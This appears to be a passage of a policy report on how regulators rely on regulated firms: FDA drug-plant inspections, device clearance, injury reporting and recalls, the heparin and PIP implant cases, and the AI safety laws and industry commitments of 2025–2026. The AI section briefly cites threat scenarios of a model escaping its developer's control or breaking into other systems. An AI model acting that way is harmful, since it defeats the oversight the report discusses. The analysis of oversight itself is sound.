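A better test began in March 2022. The FDA planned about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections of drug plants in India and China, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). "Unannounced" inspections can come with up to 72 hours' warning, and "announced" ones with at least eight weeks'. An internal review of the first phase in India mostly found practical difficulties, such as one plant that had gone out of business and another whose staff told the inspectors it wasn't ready for inspection. In October 2025 Sweeney said the trial was about 61% complete, with the evaluation still in progress and no results to report.

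Even the finished trial may be hard to interpret. For safety, the FDA sends two inspectors on each unannounced visit, but it has usually sent one on foreign inspections. If the announced visits in the trial use only one inspector, the surprise visits might find more faults because two people are looking.

In May 2025, before the results were in, the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections at foreign plants. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that the agency made more of them in the year to September 2026 than in the year before. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 217 drug and device plants inspected in India and 218 in China in the 2025 fiscal year, but it doesn't separate announced visits from surprise ones. Unless the FDA chooses plants for surprise visits at random, a simple comparison of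 surprise and announced visits will mix the effect of surprise with the reasons the FDA picked those plants.

The share of FDA inspections in India that got the worst grade fell from 12% in 2015 to 8% in 2025, according to *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report published by Vision IAS, an exam-preparation company. The summary says that inspections became more frequent and less predictable over the decade, although the GAO's figures show fewer Indian inspections in 2023 than in 2019. The factories may have improved, but the FDA may also have visited a different mix of factories.

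### The pandemic pause

In March 2020 the FDA stopped most inspections of drug factories. It returned to normal operations in the United States in July 2021 and began to do so abroad in March 2022. Meanwhile, companies kept making and importing drugs. The GAO counted inspections by fiscal year, which ends on September 30.

| Location | Inspections, 2019 | Inspections, 2021 | Inspections, 2023 | Plants subject to inspection, January 2024 |
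| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 305 | 9 | 212 | 592 |
| China | 167 | 25 | 90 | 487 |
| Other foreign countries | 505 | 25 | 319 | 1,684 |
| United States | 694 | 306 | 444 | 1,980 |
| Total | 1,671 | 365 | 1,065 | 4,743 |

The chance that the FDA would inspect a factory in India fell almost to zero for a year. If factories had been maintaining their standards because of the threat of inspection, some of them should have let those standards drop.

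The share of FDA inspections that got the worst grade rose from 13% in 2019 to 30% in 2021, while the number fell by about half, from roughly 220 to 110. The FDA had cut its routine visits the most and kept many of the ones it makes when it already suspects a problem, so the higher share doesn't by itself show that manufacturers got worse.

A study led by the economist Emily Cuddy reached a similar conclusion about which plants the FDA chose to inspect. Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, reports that factories inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of bad practices as those the FDA did not inspect. That could explain much of the rise in bad results. By 2023, when routine visits were common again, the share of bad results was back near its old level. A widespread decline in standards would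 probably have lasted longer, unless factories improved their practices once they knew inspectors were returning.

Cuddy and colleagues also found that factories complied less well with the rules when more time had passed since their last inspection. This comes closer to measuring what happens between visits. The FDA normally tries to visit risky plants more often, so plants with long gaps should be safer, and their worse compliance suggests that standards had declined. That inference is weaker for the pandemic, when the agency picked out plants with bad records, some of which had gone a long time without a visit.

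The Heritage Foundation's *Errant FDA Policy and Dramatic Rise of Device and Drug Recalls* links the increase in drug recalls since 2020 to the lack of inspections. The timing fits, but recalls can also rise when inspectors return and find old faults.

A better comparison might be between factories that had a routine inspection in early 2020, just before the pause, and similar ones that happened to be due a few weeks later and waited for years. If the second group went on to have more recalls, the missed inspections would be the likely reason. The long gaps would make this a good test. By September 2024, about 2,000 plants, or 42%, had still not been inspected since before the pandemic, according to an Associated Press count in Fortune (2024). Nobody seems to have published such a study.

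### Random inspections of workplaces

California's workplace safety agency, unlike the FDA, has chosen some of its inspections at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Because the selection was random, the inspected workplaces shouldn't have been more dangerous than the others to begin with.

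Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The average injury therefore cost nearly a fifth less, possibly because serious injuries fell the most. It could also be partly luck, since a few very expensive injuries can account for much of the total. The researchers found no harm to the firms' sales, employment or survival.

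According to the foundation Arnold Ventures, the same researchers later studied a federal programme that inspected workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. They found that each randomly assigned inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over the following five years. An employer that had cleaned up only for the inspector would not have had fewer injuries years later.

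These are the best results available on whether an outside check makes a company more careful, and they show that it can. But they measure only the effect of a visit. All the employers, including those in the comparison group, already knew that an inspector might come, so the trials can't show how that possibility affected them. If it had made them complacent, for instance because they assumed an inspector would point out any hazard, the trials wouldn't have detected this.

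Workplaces also differ from drug factories in ways that probably make inspection work better. An inspector can see an unguarded saw and tell the employer to put a guard on it. Fewer injuries then usually lower the employer's insurance premiums. A drug company that skips a purity test saves money, and neither the inspector nor the patient may ever find out.

### What a bad finding costs

An inspection's effect on a company depends on what follows the inspector's report. A factory that gets the FDA's middle grade essentially receives a list of corrections, which in the model does little to restore the firm's effort. A factory whose products are banned from import can lose most of its American business.

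In American data from 2000 to 2022, the companies that buy drugs for pharmacies and hospitals cut their purchases of a recalled drug by about 60%, but hardly changed what they bought after a failed inspection. Manufacturers therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to avoid a recall than to avoid a bad inspection, unless the FDA itself makes a bad inspection expensive.

The FDA has described some manufacturers as behaving much as the theory of relaxation would predict. It says it often sees quality problems when firms rely on periodic inspections to tell them what to correct and lack a strong internal system for detecting faults. The agency is well placed to notice this, but it mostly sees the cases that went wrong and hasn't said how common they are.

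Ridley worries about a different group, the makers of cheap generic drugs. He told PharmaVoice that they face a "race to the bottom" on cost and may skimp on quality if they know that an inspection is unlikely. Such a company expects nobody to catch its mistakes, which is different from relaxing because the FDA will catch them. More inspections would make the generic drug maker more careful, but a company that relies on inspectors for feedback might respond by doing even less of its own checking.

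The FDA is struggling to make visits likely. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 inspectors for its main pool of about 230 positions and lost the same number, according to the GAO. Sweeney has said that the agency can't routinely inspect every plant every two years, and that as a result "There is less predictability about when we will come", RAPS reported. Unpredictability helps if a factory could get a visit at any time, but in the example with the $5 million finding, it doesn't help once the yearly chance of a visit falls below 20%. In 2023 the FDA made 36 inspections for every 100 drug plants in India, 22 in the United States and 18 in China, and some of those were to check on a new drug or a complaint.

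Nobody has directly measured what factories do between inspections. Recalls, injuries and inspection grades depend on the inspector's work and luck as well as the company's effort. The factories themselves hold better records, because drug makers have to document every batch and investigate every failed test. A researcher with access to those records could compare the months before and after an announced inspection to see whether staff rejected more batches when they knew an inspector was coming. The results would be least reliable at factories like Ranbaxy's, where a passed test was weak evidence of a drug's quality.

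## How far medical regulators rely on the companies they regulate

Regulators get much of their information about a drug or device from the company that makes it, under laws designed to work this way. Companies run their own trials and report injuries from their own products. Device makers can get 510(k) clearance in the United States by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, and in the European Union they pay the notified bodies that certify their devices.

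Lawmakers designed these arrangements, and anyone can read the rules to learn who is supposed to check what. Regulators can also come to rely on companies without anyone deciding that they should. An agency's policy may require staff to check a company's work, but they stop because they are short of time or have come to trust the company. Doctors, patients and even the company may still believe that the check takes place.

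### Studies promised after approval

The FDA can withhold approval of a new drug until it gets better evidence. It gives up most of this leverage when it approves a drug on limited evidence and lets the company finish the research later. Under accelerated approval, for example, a cancer drug can go on sale because it shrinks tumours, while the company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer.

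Many companies have been slow to run these trials. NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) reviewed 30 years of federal data and found that 50 of the confirmatory studies then outstanding, or 42%, had begun more than a year after approval or hadn't begun. Four hadn't begun after more than ten years. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

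The FDA's own figures, which cover every kind of study it requires after approving a drug, look better. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, 70% of the required studies that were open in fiscal 2024 were on time. But the FDA adds about 300 new requirements a year, and a study ordered last year has had little chance to fall behind, so older studies are more informative. Of 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had completed 35% six years later, and 24% were delayed.

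*The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported in September 2026 that hundreds of these studies were behind schedule. RAPS reported that another group of researchers looked for the results of required and promised trials up to the end of 2025 and found that companies had completed and published most of them, though often late. Both findings can be true, because most of the studies get done, but only after doctors have prescribed the product for years without knowing the results.

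When the FDA requires a company to study a product it already sells, the company usually has the means to do the study. Its incentive is weak because the study could end sales of the product, and even a good result would only protect sales the company already has.

These later studies matter for medical devices because the evidence at approval seems to be a poor predictor of which devices will fail. Maryam Mooghali of the Yale School of Medicine and colleagues examined 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval. According to RAPS, they found almost nothing about the device, its trials or its review that was associated with a later recall. A sample of 193 could easily miss moderate effects, so better trials may still be useful.

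### Devices cleared because they resemble older ones

In a 510(k) clearance, the FDA relies on an earlier device, called the predicate, as well as on the manufacturer. Years of safe use of the predicate are real evidence that a close copy is safe. A predicate that turned out to be dangerous provides much worse evidence, but the rules don't stop a manufacturer from choosing one.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) measured how often this happens among devices that later had serious problems. It examined 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices that descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices that descended from similar predicates without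 one, with a margin of error from 3.6 to 11.4.

A copied defect would explain this, but there are other explanations. Some kinds of product, such as infusion pumps, are hard to make safe whoever designs them, and matching can only partly account for that. A company with poor quality control may also base its new products on its own old ones.

A second team found that new devices were 81% more likely than average to be recalled if their predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The team also found fewer recalls among devices with older predicates, which supports the idea that a long record has some value. Clearing a device while its predicate is under recall is fairly rare, happening in 4.3% of cases, according to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*.

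The bigger weakness is that a chain of comparisons may never reach a clinical trial. Each device can resemble the one before it, yet the tenth can differ a good deal from the first without anyone having tested any of them in patients. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced these chains for surgical meshes, the synthetic nets that surgeons use to support damaged tissue. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants. Two of the 11 were on sale before the 1976 law, and the FDA's website had no safety data for them. Six more lacked the public summary that the law requires. The other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests without giving results and presented no clinical data. The FDA may have seen evidence that it didn't publish.

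Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices on the American market got there by the same route, 510(k), which doesn't require manufacturers to test a product on people first, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out.

None of this proves that clearance produces worse devices than premarket approval. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* followed both kinds from 2008 to 2017:

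| Chance of a recall within nine years | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any recall | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Class I recall | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Approved devices are recalled more often mainly because they are more dangerous to begin with. A faulty heart valve can kill a patient, and doctors and regulators watch heart valves more closely than surgical drapes. Raw recall rates therefore don't show how much safety the FDA loses by relying on predicates. The comparison between devices based on recalled predicates and those based on unrecalled ones is better evidence, because all of these devices reached the market by the same route.

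### Reports of harm that companies file

After a device goes on sale, the FDA learns about injuries mostly from the manufacturer. Manufacturers file about 95% of the reports in the FDA's public database, according to *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Cunningham and Kao, 2025). A manufacturer must report within 30 days of learning that its device may have killed or seriously injured someone, or has malfunctioned in certain ways.

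Most reports arrive on time. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis of 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022:

| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
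| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were certainly late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. The press release gave a figure of more than 1.2 million because it included all the reports with unusable dates. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on Class III devices, which can do the most harm, were late, compared with 6.9% for Class I.

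Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. That looks more like serious trouble at a few companies than a general habit of delay. The researchers couldn't tell whether these companies had hidden bad news, lost track of complaints or taken a long time to investigate them.

Reports that companies never file are harder to count than late ones. The news organisation ProPublica and its partners found that Philips had received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines before it began a recall, and hadn't notified the FDA. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit of how the FDA oversees recalls, describes another case. In 2023 an FDA inspector visited a company that made warming blankets for patients with hypothermia and learned that some blankets had overheated and burned people. The company hadn't reported the burns and had no proper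 procedure for doing so, so the FDA couldn't have discovered them by reviewing reports at its offices.

### The reports that stayed out of public view

For twenty years the FDA also let some manufacturers report injuries without the reports appearing in the public database. On July 31, 1997, it wrote to the makers of 12 types of device, including pacemaker electrodes, breast implants and mechanical heart valves, about a new programme called Alternative Summary Reporting. The programme, which began in 1999, let companies send a summary every quarter instead of a separate report on each injury within 30 days.

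The FDA's summary reporting programme was meant to save work for both the FDA and companies, since the number of reports was rising and many described problems the FDA already knew about. The FDA left the summaries out of its public database because their format didn't fit. The programme grew to cover 102 types of device and took in about 6 million reports between 1999 and 2019. Over the same period, the public database received about 9 million reports for more than 4,000 types.

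Hardly anyone outside the companies knew about the database. According to Cunningham and Kao, the FDA had set it up without public notice or a regulation. Doctors, safety experts and former FDA officials, including former deputy commissioner Robert Califf, hadn't heard of it. A sales representative could show a surgeon a stapler's public record without mentioning the reports missing from it. In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett revealed the programme in Kaiser Health News. The FDA ended it that June and published the reports.

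Cunningham and Kao used the release to study how companies respond to bad news about products. They compared device types that had reports in the hidden database with types that had none, before and after 2019. Applications for new devices fell by 19% in the types with reports, relative to the types without.

The companies might have cut their applications because they could no longer hide injuries involving their own devices, or because they had learned about injuries involving their competitors'. The timing helps to separate these explanations. The FDA began to withdraw the exemption in 2017 and published the old reports in 2019. Companies whose own devices had injuries in the database cut their applications after 2017, when they could no longer keep new injuries private. Companies whose competitors had injuries in it cut theirs after 2019, when they could read about them. The later drop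 was larger overall. Applications also fell for devices that weren't in the programme but shared predicates with devices that were.

A manufacturer in the programme knew about the injuries from its own staplers but not how many people its competitors' staplers had injured, so it couldn't tell whether the problem was its own design or the way all staplers work. Surgeons and hospitals knew even less. Only the FDA held reports from every company and could see the full danger, but it had asked for summaries to reduce the time it spent on reports, and not all of its staff knew about the programme.

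The effect on safety is less certain. Companies new to the exposed markets introduced more novel devices, which Cunningham and Kao judge to be safer and of higher quality. They measured both using patents rather than injuries. Established companies moved their research elsewhere. A 19% fall in applications could mean that patients lost useful products, or that companies dropped ideas that the injury reports had shown to be bad.

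There are also reasons to be careful with the 19% figure. The exposed types had been much busier than the rest before 2019, and the gap had started to close by 2017. The pandemic followed within a year, although the result held when Cunningham and Kao excluded products made for it. Some companies may also have feared lawsuits once the reports were public. The explanation for the decline is less settled than the decline itself. Cunningham and Kao gave more weight to the loss of secrecy in a December 2024 draft than they did eight months later.

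### Checks that lapse when staff are short

The summary reports were a deliberate policy, though poorly publicised. The FDA's oversight of device recalls is a clearer case of a regulator deferring to companies without anyone having decided that it should.

Companies recalled 3,934 medical devices between October 2019 and September 2024, and GAO found that the manufacturer had identified the problem in 96% of cases. The FDA identified it in 145 cases and formally requested a recall once. It has been able to order a device recall since 1990 but has done so only four times, most recently in 1992. Companies may agree to recalls they would otherwise resist because the FDA has this power, so its rare use alone isn't evidence of weakness.

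The 96% is also ambiguous. Manufacturers receive the complaints and the broken devices, so they should find most problems first, but the percentage would also be very high if the regulator had stopped looking. The figures omit any problem that neither the company nor the FDA has found.

Once a recall starts, the manufacturer writes the plan, carries it out and reports its progress to the FDA. The FDA can suggest changes to the plan but can't require them without first going through the slow process of ordering a recall. Its policy is to review the company's progress reports and to check, sometimes in person, that hospitals have received the warning and acted on it. Officials told GAO that they often skip both steps because they don't have enough staff. They concentrate on starting and classifying recalls, and on the most dangerous devices.

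The FDA has fallen furthest behind on the last step, deciding whether the company has made every reasonable effort to fix or remove the device. It is supposed to decide within three months after a manufacturer says it has finished a recall, but it missed this target in 74% of the recalls it had closed. Even for Class I recalls, the average wait was 263 working days. During that wait, the main evidence that a dangerous device was out of use was the manufacturer's own statement.

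These recalls all began before the large staff cuts of 2025, so the cuts can't have caused the problem. But they did stop one attempt to fix it. In late 2024 the FDA had started hiring three more people for recall work and had signed a contract for a fourth. A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 ended that effort, and the government cancelled the contract.

The FDA as a whole lost 3,859 employees in 2025 and another 473 by mid-February 2026, which left it with 16,602 (FoodNavigator-USA, *Trump purge at FDA and USDA triggers food safety ‘brain drain’*, 2026). It has since begun to rebuild. In October, RAPS's *Tarver* described the agency's device centre as on a "recruiting tear", but in November the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026).

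GAO's *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety is Getting Harder at FDA* (2026) says that a new inspector may need two to three years of training. ProPublica reported that about a third of the FDA's drug inspectors already lacked the experience to inspect a foreign plant alone, and that cuts to support staff had slowed the others. In February 2026 GAO said that nobody yet knew what effect the cuts would have. Any effect on injuries would take years to appear, and some of it might go undetected because an agency with fewer staff also finds fewer faults.

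The FDA's funding has a similar effect. GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* shows that fees from regulated companies rose from about 23% of the FDA's funding in 2008 to 48% in 2024. In return for most of these fees, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, such as deadlines for reviewing applications. It can spend drug fees on monitoring drugs that are already on sale. The law on device fees doesn't explicitly allow the same for devices, except for a few tasks such as evaluating studies that the FDA required at approval. When money is tight, the FDA therefore has fewer deadlines and less funding for monitoring old devices than for reviewing new ones.

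The FDA's recall staff seem to know that they are missing things and told the auditors so, which suggests a shortage of staff rather than misplaced trust. In the model of two checkers who rely on each other, by contrast, the regulator does less because it believes that the company is doing more. The consequence for patients is the same, but doubling the staff might not stop an agency from trusting companies too much.

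### The case for relying on companies

The best argument for relying on manufacturers is that they know the most about their products. A device maker has the design files, the test results, the customers' complaints and often the broken device. An FDA official investigating why a pump failed would probably start by asking the engineers who built it.

Checking everything independently would also cost far more than any government spends. The FDA had about $750 million for devices in 2023 and oversees more than 190,000 distinct devices, or roughly $3,900 per device. Its device staff review 2 to 4 million adverse event reports a year. If the agency also repeated companies' trials, it would have to put more volunteers through them, and patients would wait longer for new treatments that could help them.

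Companies that lie to the FDA can also face prosecution. Ranbaxy, the drug maker whose Indian factory retested failed materials until they passed, agreed in 2013 to pay $500 million to settle U.S. criminal and civil charges. If faking tests would save a company $10 million and getting caught would cost it $500 million, the fraud is worth the risk only when the chance of getting caught is below 2%.

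This defence works well for drug trials, because a company has to expect that the FDA will check its results. It works less well for injury reports and recalls. The FDA can't examine a complaint it never received, and a manufacturer that knows the agency has stopped reading progress reports may put its chance of being caught below 2%. Punishment also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because a company that sincerely believes its device is safe will report that it is safe.

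Each manufacturer knows its own product best, but only someone who collects reports from all the manufacturers can see a pattern across several of them. The FDA can't leave that job to the companies because competitors don't share the complaints they receive.

### Contaminated heparin

Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract from pig intestines. Around the end of 2007, American patients began to have sudden allergic reactions and dangerous drops in blood pressure after receiving it, many of them during dialysis. A children's hospital in Missouri noticed a cluster of these reactions and alerted public health officials in January 2008. Baxter, which sold about half the heparin in the United States, began recalling it that month.

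In March the FDA identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, an altered form of a substance found in animal cartilage. It was far cheaper than heparin and behaved like heparin in the standard tests. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths in patients who had these symptoms after taking heparin, though it couldn't establish that the contaminant had caused each one.

Baxter bought its active ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), a Wisconsin company. SPL got much of it from Changzhou SPL, a Chinese plant it partly owned. That plant bought crude heparin from dealers, who collected it from small workshops. The table lists what each party did and what it seems to have counted on.

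| Party | What it did | What it seems to have counted on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changzhou SPL | Bought crude heparin without adequately checking its suppliers | Standard tests would reveal bad material |
| SPL | Sold the ingredient to Baxter | Its Chinese plant controlled its suppliers, and the same tests would catch any failure |
| Baxter | Tested the heparin and audited the Chinese plant in September 2007 without finding the problem | SPL knew where the material came from |
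| FDA | Allowed the plant to supply the American market in 2004 without inspecting it | It had already inspected the plant, which it had confused with another of a similar name |
| Chinese drug regulator | Didn't inspect the plant, which had registered as a chemical company | The importing country would check drugs meant for its own patients |

FDA inspectors did not inspect the Changzhou plant until February 2008. They found that it had no adequate system for evaluating its suppliers and no proof that its process removed impurities. Baxter's auditor had passed the plant five months earlier.

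Several organisations in this chain had a duty to check for problems. Baxter was responsible for the drug it sold, and in 2011 a jury in Chicago ordered it and SPL to pay $625,000 over one patient's death. But nobody with a duty to American patients was monitoring the workshops and dealers, where the contaminant probably entered.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to about 300,000 women worldwide. PIP's file for its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, described a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel that it made itself. A British expert group later found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no sign that the gel was toxic.

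TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP from 1997 to 2010. It reviewed the company's design file and quality system, and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew in advance when the inspectors were coming, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told the police that staff had hidden the evidence before they arrived.

| Party | What it did | What it seems to have counted on |
| --- | --- | --- |
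| PIP | Used an unapproved gel and hid it | Inspectors would announce their visits and wouldn't test the implants |
| TÜV Rheinland | Checked documents and procedures, but not the implants or the purchase records | The documents described what the factory really did |
| French authorities | Let the implants stay on sale until March 2010 | The certificate was sound, and surgeons would report any serious problem |
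| Surgeons and patients | Chose implants with the European safety mark | Someone had examined the product itself |

The French medical products agency inspected the factory in March 2010, after reports of ruptures had increased, and took the implants off the market within weeks. Anyone who had compared the factory's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold could have discovered the fraud years earlier. A warning had also come from the United States in 2000, when the FDA inspected PIP and criticised its manufacturing of a different product, implants filled with salt water.

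PIP went bankrupt in 2010, which left TÜV Rheinland as the only party that could still pay large damages. The courts then had to decide what a certifier owes to patients who have never hired it. In Germany, Elisabeth Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it should have looked at delivery notes and invoices. The case went to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps to investigate if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The Court let each country decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason to be suspicious.

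In 2020, in another PIP case, the same German court held that the certification rules do protect patients, so a notified body that breaks them can owe patients damages. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and the country's highest court overturned the appeal court's decision in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The certifier has always maintained that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it too.

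The 2017 ruling gives notified bodies an incentive to look only at documents, because they have to investigate once they have grounds for suspicion, and documents alone will seldom provide any. EU rules that took effect in 2021 partly address this by requiring a surprise audit at least once every five years. The manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays it. American device makers also pay fees to the FDA, but they can't choose a more lenient regulator instead.

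### Fraud, error and relaxation

There is little evidence that the two disasters happened because companies and regulators had grown careless by relying on each other.

The PIP case was a fraud, for which a French court convicted Mas in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. He used cheap gel expecting TÜV Rheinland to miss it, whereas a company that had relaxed would have expected TÜV Rheinland to find and correct the problem. The contaminated heparin was probably a fraud too, since the contaminant doesn't occur naturally and somebody had a financial reason to add it, though no court has established who did.

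The FDA's failure to inspect Changzhou SPL began when officials confused two names. They hadn't decided that the plant was trustworthy, and they would probably have made the same mistake even if Baxter had tested its heparin twice as thoroughly. But the error caused harm because the FDA inspected so few Chinese plants that nobody noticed the omission for four years.

Baxter is the most likely case of a company relaxing its own checks. It tested its heparin with the methods the official standard required, and it may have stopped there because a supplier, an auditor and the FDA all seemed to vouch for the product. It may equally not have known that another substance could pass those tests. Determining which explanation is right would require Baxter's internal records from before 2008, especially any proposal to test further and managers' reasons for rejecting it.

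The same uncertainty applies to late injury reports and overdue studies. A company that is late to report complaints about its device may be concealing them, may have lost them, or may assume that the FDA will spot any serious pattern in the reports from hospitals. An outsider who sees only that a report arrived 200 days late can't tell which explanation is correct.

Several of the companies that handled heparin between the workshop and the patient tested it, but they used essentially the same tests, so whoever added the contaminant had to get past only one kind of check. The official standard now includes tests that can detect the contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate.

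## Who is now expected to catch which AI dangers

The AI laws in force at the end of 2026 mostly require developers to describe how they look for dangers and then do what they described. Officials can question developers and fine those that break the rules. But no American or European law requires officials to examine a frontier model before people use it, the way FDA staff examine a new heart valve. Developers have also made voluntary promises, some of which depend on what their rivals do.

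### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise on each one. For example, the company must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, so a company that used none could comply by saying so.

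SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records and caused $5 million in damage, the harm would be far below this threshold. Harm that builds up over years, such as people gradually losing skills they have handed to AI, doesn't count however large it becomes, because it doesn't come from a single incident.

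A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The smallest company with these duties earns about $42 million a month. If following its framework delayed a model and cost the company a tenth of one month's revenue, paying the fine would be cheaper. Public embarrassment may be a stronger incentive to comply than the fine.

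SB 53 also applies to models that a company uses only internally. Every three months by default, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state has no access to the model itself.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Developers don't have to follow it until January 1, 2027.

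The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, though models released before that month have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce any "systemic" risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year after they took effect. It can request information, get access to a model or have one recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

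Even so, the EU relies heavily on providers' assessments of their own models. Most large developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties. Under the Code, the provider identifies the risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, tests the model, judges whether it passes and sends the Commission a report. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample safety framework that marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. One passage from the Code requires only a "high-level description" of how the company assesses and reduces risk.

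The Code calls for independent outside evaluators unless a provider can't find qualified ones or its model is similar enough to one it already considers safe. The second exception resembles 510(k) clearance for medical devices and has the same weakness, since a mistake about the first model carries over to the next. The Commission can still demand access to a model and evaluate it, but it would need a reason to choose that model and staff who could test it.

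The AI Act generally applies once a provider puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before then. So a developer could run a very capable model internally for months with few or no duties under the Act.

### Government testing institutes

The United States and the United Kingdom each have an institute that tests frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily. The accounting and consulting firm EY reports that on May 5 the Trump administration announced agreements under which several leading developers would give the American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to models before release. President Trump's June 2 order set up the voluntary 30-day review. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a May draft reportedly provided for 90 days.

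Fortune (2026) reported that the federal review looks for national security risks. King & Spalding notes that the order calls for a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, so at least part of the review will stay secret. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly finished the framework for the reviews in early August but declined to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the president on September 9 to ask for its release.

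There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since developers can't train their models to pass a test they haven't seen, and publishing a detailed cyberattack test could help attackers. But secrecy also means a hospital that wants to buy an AI model can't find out whether the government tested for anything that matters to hospitals. In the model of the firm and the regulator, the worst results came when the firm overestimated the regulator, and secrecy makes that mistake easier to make.

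The government AI safety institutes have tried to keep their tests from being treated as safety approvals. When the British government set up its institute in 2023, it said that testing was not meant to declare any system "safe" and that companies remained responsible for their decisions to release models. When the British and American institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they described their findings as preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a verdict on the model's safety. The FDA gave Medtronic a similar warning about device clearance in 1982, but the company still argued in court that clearance protected it from liability.

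### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed what most news reports called an accord. Its title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*; Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

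The companies promised to do four things:

- Introduce "robust internal controls". These include monitoring what a model can do and whether it pursues what people intend, and preventing it from breaking into other systems. The staff responsible must have enough authority to act.
- Have an internal team check the company's models and controls.
- Bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work.
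- Set up a committee of the board of directors to review the reports from both.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", includes no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The law firm Mintz (2026) describes a House draft from June that would require outside audits, but Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball.

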